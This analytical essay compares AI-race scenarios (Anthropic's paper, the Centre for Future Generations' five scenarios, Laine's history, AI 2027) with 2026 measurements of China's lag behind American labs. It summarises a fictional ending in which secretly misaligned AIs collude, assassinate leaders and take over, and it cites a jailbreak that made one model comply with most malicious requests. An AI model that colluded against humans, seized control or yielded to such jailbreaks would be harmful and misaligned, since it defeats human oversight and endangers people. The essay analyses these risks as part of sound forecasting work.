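Anthropic objects to calling the competition a race, because that suggests "a finish line, after which one side will conclusively secure victory." It expects the contest to continue. The paper mentions "AI dominance", but the 24-month lead it describes isn't dominance in the strict sense. The lead would give democracies more bargaining power with China, and time to fix security flaws and set international rules.

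Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* compares most AI progress to stealth bombers. When America invented them, its enemies had slightly worse planes, whereas no other country had anything comparable to its first nuclear weapons. A country two years behind would likewise have slightly worse AI, except in the most extreme scenarios. But Anthropic also expects AI to help build its own successors, and the faster that happens, the less the bomber comparison applies.

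*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks what a country gains by reaching AGI a year or two early if it stands by while its rivals catch up. Anthropic argues that the lead would keep growing, because a stronger America would attract more allies, customers and scientists. Anthropic doesn't say what democracies would have to achieve before China reached the same capabilities in 2029 or 2030.

Anthropic gives no odds for either future, saying only that securing the longer lead "may be possible" if governments act. It sees a "high likelihood" that people will look back on 2026 as America's opportunity to break away, but doesn't estimate how likely America is to take it. The two futures also don't cover every case. China could find better algorithms even if Washington tightens its controls, or be slow to use AI even if Washington loosens them.

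### Critics, supporters and Anthropic's own interest

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that the choice between the two futures is a false one. His strongest objection is to Anthropic's expectation that armed forces will put new AI capabilities to use within weeks. Ding has studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity, for example, took decades to transform armies.

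Ding also doubts that China would be better at using AI. Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate, although China has strong cloud companies. This is a serious problem for the second scenario, in which China has slightly worse models but gains its advantage through adoption. One reader replied that Ding barely considers that AI might improve itself very quickly.

The pace of change also affects the case for chip controls. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that cutting off American chips will push China to build a better chip industry. A stronger Chinese chip industry would matter much more if AI takes a decade to change the balance of power than if it takes two years. Anthropic replies that China was already spending heavily on chips before the controls began and still can't make enough good ones.

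Other evidence supports Anthropic on the size of the compute gap. A November 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's datacenter in Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, argued in testimony in June 2026 that compute is likely to be the decisive factor. But a large gap in compute doesn't prove that the gap in models will grow. In *Anthropic urges Uncle Sam to kneecap China's AI ambitions before 2028*, Robinson (2026) questions how well the controls have worked if China is only several months behind. Anthropic thinks China would be level or ahead without them, which is plausible but hard to check.

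Anthropic is also asking the government to restrain Anthropic's competitors. In June 2026, while preparing to go public, it sought Washington's help against Alibaba. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) connects that dispute to whether the company can defend its market position. The Daily Wire's opinion piece *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World’s Global Superpowers* objects to treating Anthropic's interests as America's. Ding adds that many of the people best able to criticise the paper work for Anthropic or hope to.

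This conflict of interest matters more for the figure of 12 to 24 months, which is Anthropic's own and is given without a source or calculation. It matters less for the compute figures, because outside analysts produced them and Anthropic used the Huawei estimate that was more favorable to China.

Government restrictions can also hurt Anthropic. A month after the paper, Washington barred foreign nationals from using the company's newest models. According to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), critics said Anthropic's own warnings about AI had helped bring about the ban.

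### Would a long lead make agreement easier?

Anthropic says it supports talks with China on AI safety and thinks they are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead. If the two countries are close, companies may release models before testing them properly, and governments may avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also considers Chinese labs less careful. Only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety test results as of 2025. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

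A company with a year's lead could slow down for much longer than OpenBrain does in AI 2027 and stay ahead. But it would have to choose to slow down, and Anthropic's paper doesn't propose using the lead this way.

Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead is safer, and warns that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation. For example, they could make China less willing to accept monitoring devices on chips, which might help verify an agreement. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* raises the related danger that a country racing out of fear of a rival may create the race it wanted to avoid.

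A long lead could also provoke China into attacking American datacenters, a risk Alexander saw even with a three-month lead. If the lead were a year or more, China would have more time to see defeat coming and less hope of catching up by ordinary means. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression, but it doesn't discuss an attack meant to stop America from gaining that advantage.

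In *AI 2040*, China accepts a deal because it is losing, which partly supports Anthropic, but the deal also lets China catch up. Friedman's objection about containment therefore applies even more strongly to Anthropic's first scenario. America's lead might persuade China to negotiate, but China would probably want America to give up part of it, and in that scenario the lead keeps growing.

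## Scenarios by a European think tank and independent writers

In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published five scenarios with ten endings, in which China is anywhere from level with America to more than a year behind. They cover a wider range than Anthropic's two futures, which differ mainly in the size of America's lead. The think tank plots its scenarios on a chart by how fast AI improves and by whether one dominant actor or many competitors develop the best systems, but warns that the axes are "not precisely defined" and the positions only approximate.

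| Scenario | Progress | Who has the best AI | Gaps given | Who is in charge at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Gradual | Many companies, some with open models | An American rival matches the leader's breakthrough in 4 months (one ending) | Nobody |
| Big AI | Gradual | Five American companies | China is more than a year behind in early 2027 | The five companies, or a more open market with a strong European competitor |
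| Diplomacy | Fast | A few American and Chinese companies | None in months | Governments that license AI companies, or two rival powers |
| Arms race | Fast | One state-backed project in each country | Europe is 9 months behind by 2026. China draws level by June 2027 | Unclear (the story stops during a war), or three rival blocs |
| Take-off | Very fast | One American and one Chinese company, then others | The two companies release their best systems 2 months apart | AIs that mostly look after people, or one AI that doesn't |

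The Plateau scenario is already out of date because AI progress didn't stall in 2026. The Centre estimates the size of the largest training run in each scenario but not how much compute each country or company has, so readers can't check the gaps it describes between them against compute shares, as they can with AI 2027.

### A one-year lead as a yes-or-no question

In AI 2027, the gap came from estimates of compute and theft. The Centre for Future Generations instead treated the gap as an input. Its staff listed 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI, then kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. They turned each into a yes-or-no question. One asks whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. Two concern leads:

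- Is one developer at least a year ahead of its competitors?
- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?

Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The staff discarded sets that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten stories because they thought more would overwhelm readers. They then revised the stories with the help of 20 outside experts.

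The Centre says a long lead would matter because the leader would have more time to work on alignment and governments would find it easier to intervene, but it doesn't explain why it set the threshold at one year. None of the finished stories has one developer a year ahead of all the others. The year-long gap in Big AI is between countries, and three of the five American companies are nearly level. The stories therefore don't show whether a company with a long lead would use it for safety.

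One of the rules for discarding combinations also removed more than the staff seem to have intended. It excludes any future with both a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead over China, unless there is an international agreement. This makes sense if the front-runner is American. But an American developer that is behind China also counts as "less than 1 year ahead" of it, so the rule excludes futures in which China leads everyone by a year. It removes 64 of the 512 combinations, and China has no clear lead in any of the ten endings.

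The staff considered including decisive strategic advantage as a separate factor. They defined it as AI being able to undermine nuclear deterrence, for example by greatly improving missile defence. They dropped it because they thought superintelligence would probably bring it anyway. Their reasoning leaves out timing. If two rivals reach superintelligence two months apart, it isn't obvious that either gains such an advantage over the other.

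While the Centre was working on the scenarios, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba released competitive open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The staff took this as a sign that America's lead might narrow, so they added an ending to Take-off in which more companies and countries have advanced AI.

### A long lead, a stolen lead and a small lead

In Big AI, export controls leave China short of chips, and it falls more than a year behind. The five American companies don't need a large lead over one another to become powerful. In one ending, they are rumoured to have divided the world market among themselves. They also own the cloud services, phone software and office tools that people use to reach AI, so a foreign competitor can't win customers just by building an equally good model. When the companies still operating in Europe threaten to leave, the European Union has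 no good alternative to offer its citizens. In the other ending, a European company builds a model that rivals the best American ones at most popular tasks, and Europe can let one American company leave.

Arms race is closer to AI 2027. In 2026, the American president secretly combines the work of the three leading AI companies, while China pools its companies' compute. China wants to steal an American model but waits for a better one because it expects only one chance. The theft succeeds in early 2027, and China has caught up by June, although it has trouble running the stolen models efficiently on its own chips. It then falls "somewhat behind" again because it has worse infrastructure and lacks practical knowledge that the stolen files don't contain.

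This similarity isn't independent support for AI 2027's account of the theft. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts who commented on the Centre's drafts, and the Centre used AI 2027's compute forecast as an upper limit for most of its own estimates.

In Arms race, the crisis occurs because China falls behind for a second time. In February 2028, an American cyberattack sets China back by a month. America could have superhuman AI before 2029, according to projections, and China's president fears that it could then disable China's nuclear weapons. He proposes a pause in military AI, but America refuses because neither side could verify it. A month later, China either invades Taiwan or blockades it. The blockade leads to a nuclear standoff in which America agrees to pause some of its military AI programmes if China does the same. America is ahead in AI throughout, but it gains very little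 from its lead because China can still threaten unacceptable damage.

The Centre's staff at first assumed that such a race would end in open conflict. Their experts persuaded them that a long, hostile stalemate was also plausible, so they wrote both endings.

The two leading companies in Take-off are FrontierAI in America and UnboundAI in China. UnboundAI is short of compute until China's president arranges an alliance with a larger company that gives it five times as much. In late 2027, FrontierAI releases an open model that it describes as AGI, and UnboundAI releases a comparable one two days later. The companies look level to the public, but FrontierAI's model is already five months out of date. If UnboundAI has released its best work, it is roughly five months behind. AI has by then made research at both companies about three times faster, so that gap equals about 15 months of research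 at the earlier pace.

In November 2028, FrontierAI releases a far more capable system called Pantheon. UnboundAI follows two months later with a set of superintelligent agents called Sage. Even this gap reflects when the companies chose to release their systems. FrontierAI was already using Pantheon internally in the summer of 2028, and its chief executive agreed to release it only after the president asked and Pantheon itself argued in favour.

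Take-off then splits into two endings. In one, AIs run most of the economy and help create what is in effect a world government. People are healthy and rich but increasingly feel they are no longer in control. In the other, most of the advanced AIs are secretly misaligned, and many of their goals conflict. They negotiate for months because a fight could destroy them all, then agree to build a single successor, Descendent, whose goals are a weighted compromise between theirs. Drones kill dozens of political and business leaders within 24 hours, and Descendent takes over. By 2196, only 220 million people are left, living comfortably in enclaves they can't leave. The enclaves exist because a few of the original AIs cared about humans.

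The Centre doesn't say how the AIs chose the weights, so we can't tell whether Pantheon's two-month head start gave it a larger share. A deal between AIs also produces a single ruler in AI 2027. In both scenarios, close competition stops any one AI from defeating the others, but it doesn't protect humans from an agreement among them.

Each pair of endings shares the same story until it splits, so the leads are the same in both. In the two endings of Take-off, whether people prosper or lose everything depends on whether the AIs are aligned, not on the size of the lead.

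### Laine's fifteen-year stalemate

Other writers had published detailed stories of this kind before AI 2027. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander named Joshua Clymer, who wrote *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), and Rudolf Laine, though he considered AI 2027 more detailed than their work.

Laine (2025), in *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, follows one path in which no company or country ever pulls decisively ahead of its main rival. He names real companies and gives these gaps:

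| Period | Who is behind | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2027 | Open models, compared with the leading companies' | Never more than a year |
| About 2026 | Huawei's AI chips, compared with Nvidia's | 12–16 months |
| 2027–2028 | Open-source tools for proving that software is correct | About 6 months |
| About 2029 | China's chip industry | A year or two |
| Early 2030s | China's best AI | About a year |
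| Early 2030s | China's use of AI across its economy | 2–3 years |
| Mid-2030s | The European Union's adoption of robots | A few years |

Laine gives no lag in months between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because they specialise in different things. In 2028, Anthropic has the most intelligent model, OpenAI has the one that works best with other products, and Google leads in mathematics and physics.

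In Laine's story, Anthropic also has AIs that are superhuman at coding and AI research, roughly the point at which OpenBrain starts to race ahead in AI 2027, but Anthropic doesn't pull ahead as dramatically. Its AIs still have to wait for compute-heavy experiments, and they aren't much better than people at judging which ideas are worth pursuing. Thousands of other AI systems are already doing whatever a newcomer might make money from, so a slightly better AI finds few easy opportunities. A rogue AI would struggle to defeat everyone else for similar reasons.

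One commenter accepted that experiments would slow the AIs down but calculated that they would still reach superintelligence in less than a year. Laine replied that AI research doesn't slow down in the story. AIs keep getting more intelligent, but people hardly notice because by then a lack of intelligence is holding back almost nothing in the world. If the commenter is right, a one-year lead is long enough to get from automated research to superintelligence before anyone else starts, whereas on Laine's view it gives a country somewhat better products and weapons.

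The race later moves from software to robots. The world ships 40 million humanoid robots in 2033, and by 2035 its robots do the work of about a billion people. That figure rises to 3 billion in 2036, 15 billion in 2037 and 4.5 trillion in 2040. Growth is so fast that if two countries followed this path a year apart, the leader would have five times as many robots as the other in 2037 and 7.5 times as many in 2040.

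Laine says only that America's robot boom comes "a bit before" China's, so the ratio in his story may be much smaller. He also gives America a working missile defence system by 2034. By the Centre's definition, this could be a decisive strategic advantage, unless China has a comparable system or another way to strike. But America doesn't use it to defeat China. In 2037, the two countries launch high-speed weapons at each other's uninhabited bases on Mars, and while the weapons are still accelerating, AI diplomats agree to divide the solar system. Laine doesn't say what share each country gets or why the stronger side settles.

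In Laine's scenario, China remains a superpower despite a lag of about a year, but countries further behind do much worse. The European Union gets robots only a few years after America and China, yet that delay makes it "geopolitically irrelevant". In 2036, after atrocities in Venezuela, the American president learns that the technological gap has made regime change as easy as pressing a button, and orders it. Several more governments soon fall in the same way.

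One commenter praised Laine for avoiding a world in which a single AI rules everything. Another expected the leading AI companies to replace the American government, because they would control robot armies before politicians could react. Laine disagreed. He thought politicians were good at recognising threats to their power, and pointed out that there is one government but several competing companies. By this argument, a close race between companies would help protect the state. The argument would be much weaker if the companies cooperated or the government merged them.

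In Laine's story, people lose control even though power stays divided. Researchers solve the technical side of alignment, and the AIs do what their owners ask. But anyone who refuses to hand decisions to AIs loses ground to those who hand them over. By 2040, AIs make almost all the important decisions, even where they are officially only advisers. The humans who nominally own the robots see their wealth rising and have no reason to stop. Laine thinks whatever spreads fastest then determines the future, though nobody chose that outcome.

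A commenter objected that spreading slightly faster than others usually brings only a slight advantage, and that many values are compatible with spreading fast. Laine called this a good point but replied that more intelligence would make competition tighter and leave less room for anything else. He saw plausible arguments for both endless competition and a permanent settlement. The commenter answered that an AI economy would be so rich that preserving one's values would cost almost nothing, even under fierce competition.

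### Why these writers give no odds

The Centre for Future Generations considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it. It wanted policymakers to take every scenario seriously and see which decisions could lead to each one, and it thought ranking them would distract from this.

That is a good reason if the purpose is to find weaknesses in a policy. A government that would be helpless after the theft in Arms race should probably fix the problem whether the chance of such a theft is 10% or 40%. It is a worse reason when a government can't fully pay for every measure, because it then needs some idea of which scenario is likelier. For example, better security at AI companies would help most in Arms race, while European datacenters would help most in Big AI.

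The Centre chose its ten endings for their relevance to policy, so the number of endings of each kind doesn't show how likely that kind is. The chance of a violent AI takeover isn't 10% just because only one of the ten endings is one. The Centre left out futures in which powerful open models cause no large-scale harm, for example, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to planners. The ten endings therefore include more harmful outcomes than a representative sample of plausible futures would.

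Laine gives no odds either. He says the story shows how things might go if current trends continue, and that he preferred concrete guesses to safe generalities. Alexander suggested on Astral Codex Ten that readers treat AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one in five chance that AI would progress at least that quickly. That estimate applies only to the story's pace and isn't a probability for either ending. Laine gives no similar estimate of pace, although his one-year gap between America and China depends heavily on how fast AI improves.

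Other outside writers have been just as cautious. Yitz (2025), in *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, offered a more hopeful story within days of AI 2027's publication, on a page tagged both "AI Timelines" and "Fiction". The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies future technology, described two futures for 2035. One relies on AI tools, and the other on "d/acc", an approach that favours defensive and decentralised technology. *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents them as starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements". The institute also worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to publish questions about important milestones in the two stories, so forecasters can put odds on individual steps and anyone can check those odds once the dates have passed.

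## The stated gaps compared with one another and with measurement

The leads in these scenarios are less comparable than they look, because some are details of a story, some are forecasts, and others are goals proposed for governments. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Scenario | Lead among American companies | China's lag | Date | Kind of number | Who dominates | Odds given | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
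| Kokotajlo's 2021 story | – | – ("less advanced" chatbots) | 2026 | Story detail | Nobody yet | – | Written year by year |
| AI 2027 | 3–9 months | 2 months | Late 2025 (companies), October 2027 (China) | Story detail, close to a forecast | Allied AIs, or a small American committee | Race ending likelier, no percentage | Chip shares and one theft |
| Veld's sequel | 1 month | Over 6 months, then briefly ahead | Early 2027, November 2027 | Story detail | An American-led world government, though AIs hold most of space | – | AI 2027 with a closer race |
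| Kastner's sequel | 3–6 months | – (weaker AI) | Early 2028 | Premise of the story | A chief executive, outside China's share | 2–20% for any such takeover, if AIs don't take over | AI 2027 with alignment solved |
| AI 2040, without a deal | Not "much of a lead" | – | 2030 | Forecast | AIs or a tiny group | 25–50% for a near full-speed race | Compute and judgement |
| AI 2040, with a deal | Rivals catch up | None intended | 2030–2040 | Policy target | Nobody | 3–15% that it happens | Chip counts and judgement |
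| Anthropic, tighter policy | – | 12–24 months | 2028 | Policy target | Nobody, but democracies lead | – | National compute ratios |
| Anthropic, looser policy | – | A few months | 2028 | Warning | Nobody | – | National compute ratios |
| Centre for Future Generations, Big AI | Three of five nearly level | Over a year | Early 2027 | Chosen input | Five companies, or nobody | – | Yes-or-no questions |
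| Centre for Future Generations, Arms race | One merged project | Level, then "somewhat behind" | 2027 | Chosen input | Unclear, or three blocs | – | Yes-or-no questions |
| Centre for Future Generations, Take-off | – | 2 months between releases | Late 2028 | Chosen input | AIs | – | Yes-or-no questions |
| Laine | – | About a year | Early 2030s | Story detail | Nobody | – | Current trends |

China starts behind in every scenario, usually because it has less compute. Only the AI Futures Project and its collaborators have published any odds.

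This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scenarios aren't independent. Veld and Kastner started from AI 2027, much of the AI 2027 team also wrote AI 2040, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on the Centre for Future Generations' drafts. Laine and Anthropic worked more independently, and both describe futures in which China is a year or more behind.

The sources differ on how a follower catches up. China steals a model in AI 2027, Veld's sequel and Arms race. In AI 2027 and Arms race, China also pools its companies' compute. Anthropic worries more about copying and rented chips. In AI 2040, the leader lets everyone catch up.

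Forecasters also disagree about whether a small lead is decisive. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 *Situational Awareness*, argues that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage and that every month of lead will matter for safety. In Veld's story, though, a narrow lead gets America a quarter of space, and in Laine's, a year's lead doesn't defeat China. The forecasters differ over how much a leading project can do in a few months and whether its rival can still strike back.

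### How far behind China is

AI 2027 puts DeepCent about six months behind in mid-2026. Measurements from 2026 range from two months to about eight, depending on the models and tests used.

Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to estimate how far Chinese models trail American ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Two other estimates, from Epoch AI (2026) and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), compare open-weight models with proprietary ones. These estimates are a reasonable guide to China's position because the leading open-weight model is Chinese. Raschka measures the time between the release of a model's weights and the earlier date when a public proprietary model first scored at least as well on an index by the testing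 company Artificial Analysis.

| Who | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3 at release, 2026 | 95 days |
| Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at release, November 2026 | 64 days |

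Informed observers tend to give longer lags than the shortest of these. Dan Wang's November 2026 essay *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency, puts American labs six to nine months ahead. Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models", as quoted in StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

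Part of the difference comes from measuring the lag on the day the follower releases a model, when it is shortest. The lag then grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Moonshot had planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, 100 days before K3.1 Pro's. If it published them that day, and nobody released a better open model in between, the lag rose from 95 days to 195 before K3.1 Pro cut it to 64. The average over those 100 days was 145 days, or nearly five months.

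The choice of test matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?* finds across 17 benchmarks that open models are 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions aren't online. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. The gap also varies by ability. In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models on preliminary hacking tests, although it was only about three months behind on Raschka's general index.

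According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index found that the US-China gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. That percentage can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores about 8% less than the leading proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, and is three months behind. The Stanford report also found that the two countries had traded the lead since early 2025, whereas on Epoch AI's index every frontier model from 2023 to 2025 was American.

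China's lag in months appears to have shrunk mainly because progress has become faster, judging by Epoch AI's figures. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese model on its list scored 8.7 points below the best American one. In 2026, open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, so the gap in points had hardly changed. But American companies had taken seven months to gain the 7 points between OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro that November, while the 8-point gap in 2026 corresponded to only four months. This result is rough because the two comparisons don't cover quite the same models. Even so, a shorter lag doesn't prove that China is catching up in capability.

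### Why internal models may be further apart

The benchmark comparisons cover only models that outsiders can use. As Raschka notes, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lag between internal models is

lag between releases + the leader's delay before release − the follower's delay before release.

Suppose an American company waits four months to release a finished model, while a Chinese company waits one month. If the Chinese release comes three months after the American one, the Chinese company finished its model six months later. If both companies wait equally long, the gap between releases equals the gap between finished models.

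In AI 2027, OpenBrain holds back its best models, so the public thinks the race is closer than it is. There was little sign of companies doing this in early 2026. A reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's review of their predictions speculated that customers were getting the best coding agents only about a month after the companies had them, and pointed out that Anthropic had released two versions of Claude Opus less than two and a half months apart. If companies begin to hold models back for longer, because of safety tests or fear of copying, the public gap will understate America's lead and could even shrink while the internal gap grows.

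### Which American company is ahead

Lifland and Kokotajlo replaced AI 2027's lead of 3 to 9 months with an estimate of 0 to 2 months. Release dates show why any such estimate is unreliable.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and it scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index. Google passed that score 103 days later with Gemini 3 Pro. Six days after that, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 149.9. The margin of error is about three points either way, so it is more reasonable to say that Anthropic matched GPT-5 after three and a half months, although by a strict comparison of scores it still hadn't by the end of the year.

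Companies release models at intervals, and two models rarely have the same score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* therefore considers three ways to measure a lag. An analyst can compare the follower's model with the leader's model that scores just above it, compare it with the one that scores just below, or fit a smooth line through each side's results. The paper favors smooth lines because a single pair of releases can otherwise add months to the lag or remove them.

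Going by these dates, OpenAI was more than three months ahead of Google and Anthropic for part of 2025, a lead at the low end of AI 2027's original range. Google then took first place in November, and OpenAI came within two points of it 23 days later. This record fits AI 2027's assumption that three-month gaps are possible better than its assumption that one company keeps the lead for two years.

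*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53. By that test, a Chinese company was behind Anthropic but ahead of OpenAI and Google. None of the scenarios in the table has this order, except perhaps Veld's, during China's brief lead.

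### How AI 2027 has fared so far

Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded the speed of progress, which determines how much a month's lead is worth. For 15 quantitative predictions for 2025, they compared the actual pace of change with the pace in AI 2027. Seven of the predictions concerned compute, so they averaged the grades by category to keep compute from dominating the result. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as AI 2027 predicted.

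The individual grades varied widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best AI would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI's effect on research speed was behind schedule, mainly because the team decided that it had overestimated this effect in early 2025.

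The grade has risen since then. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that real progress was 70–90% as fast as in AI 2027. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this puts the speedup from AI five months ahead of AI 2027. These estimates are compatible, because progress can have been slower than in the scenario since 2025 and still be accelerating sooner.

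METR's estimate covers a single company, and METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. If progress is twice as fast, a two-month lead equals about four months of progress at the old pace, but in the story's August 2027, the same lead gives OpenBrain the equivalent of 11 to 26 months of ordinary overall progress.

Faster research at the leading company should eventually widen its lead. If Anthropic worked at twice the old pace while a Chinese lab stayed at the old pace, the Chinese lab would fall another half month behind every month. Public models didn't show a widening lead by November 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at release than the other four open models whose lags Raschka gives. Chinese labs use AI in their research too, so they may be accelerating almost as quickly.

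### Copying models and renting chips

The US compute advantage implies a longer lead over China than nearly all recent measurements show. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts that advantage at 9 to 1, and Freedom Frequency puts it at about 7 to 1. At the growth rates used earlier to test AI 2027's derivation, those ratios correspond to a lead of 10 to 12 months if labs share their algorithms and 19 to 22 months if they don't.

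AI 2027 attributes China's short lag to theft and to Chinese companies pooling their work. But the theft in its scenario doesn't happen until February 2027, and the companies haven't visibly pooled their work, since Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba still build competing models. Something else must be helping China keep up.

Distillation may be part of the answer. Unlike a thief who copies the weights, a lab that distils a model needs access to it for long enough to collect many outputs, and then has to train its own model. The lab can stay close behind the models on sale, but it is unlikely to overtake them, and it can't distil a model that nobody outside the company can use. Distillation would not have helped DeepCent once OpenBrain decided to keep Agent-2 secret.

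Training on American models' answers probably doesn't explain all of China's progress. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers on 23 October 2026, 52 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached the same level on Raschka's index. That left little time to collect Fable 5.1's answers, train on them and test the result. Moonshot could have learned from earlier American models, but some of the improvement was probably its own work.

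American companies are trying to stop distillation. RogerDearnaley, commenting under StanislavKrym's post, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have made it much harder and that Chinese companies are starting to fall behind as a result. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also cites the crackdown and export controls, and says the lag could be up to nine months. For the lag to grow from three months to nine in a year, Chinese labs would have to progress at half the American pace.

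A new rule on chips will test another explanation. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the United States has since 19 November 2026 required licences for advanced AI chips in datacenters that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule targets the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad, which Anthropic asked the US government to restrict in May.

The rule took effect after Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, so none of the measured lags reflects the rule. If rented chips have been essential to Chinese labs, China's lag should grow during 2027. If the lag stays at a few months despite strict enforcement, Anthropic's forecast of 12 to 24 months will look much less plausible. Weak enforcement would leave the question open.

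China could respond by pooling its compute, one of the objections Parrack considers. If it put two-thirds of its chips into one project, as in AI 2027, and the leading American company had 20–27% of America's, a 9-to-1 American advantage between the countries would shrink to about 3 to 1 between the projects. That is still more than the 1.5 to 2 times that AI 2027's team estimated.

If an American company soon trains an AI that can fully automate AI research, Lifland and colleagues expect that Chinese spies could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the weights too. A recipe is less useful to a country short of chips, because that country still has to train the model.

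### What Anthropic's six-week delay cost

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data, by at least six weeks, to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is 0 to 2 months, a six-week delay would use up most of it or exceed it.

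Lifland (2026) gives a very different figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The AI Futures Project's model suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei is describing when one model begins training and Lifland is estimating when AI becomes dangerous. Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime with the models they already have, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress. It could still lose six weeks in the race to release the next model, which matters more to customers and investors.

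Anthropic has also committed, as an experiment, to a 14-day "waiting period" during which it won't use a new frontier model for research that makes its AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Separately, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to see how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

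| Measure | Delay estimated by Lifland | Delay to superintelligence estimated by Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days (dangerous capabilities) | – |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | 2 weeks (automated AI research), 4 weeks (automated white-collar work) | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same milestones, with a wait of 60–90 days | 126 days |

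A wait can set researchers back by more than its own length, because they use each model to help build the next and the delays add up. The setback is still limited, because they can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

On these estimates, a company that adopted a 60-day wait alone would fall about four months behind where it would otherwise have been. That is more than its likely lead over American rivals, which is a good reason to impose the wait on every company by law. American companies would then slow down together, but America could lose up to four months of its lead over China. Losing the full four months would put China ahead if it is now three months behind, and would roughly halve America's lead if China is eight months behind. China would lose time too if its labs depend on copying American models.

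Parrack is less worried about this, arguing that America's real advantage is its compute and that slowing down might not reduce its overall speed much, if at all. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, so it would probably require a deal with China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

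Anthropic's delay is much milder than the slowdown in AI 2027, in which OpenBrain shuts down its best AI, goes back to a weaker one and loses its entire lead. Anthropic postponed a model that didn't exist yet and kept using the ones it had.

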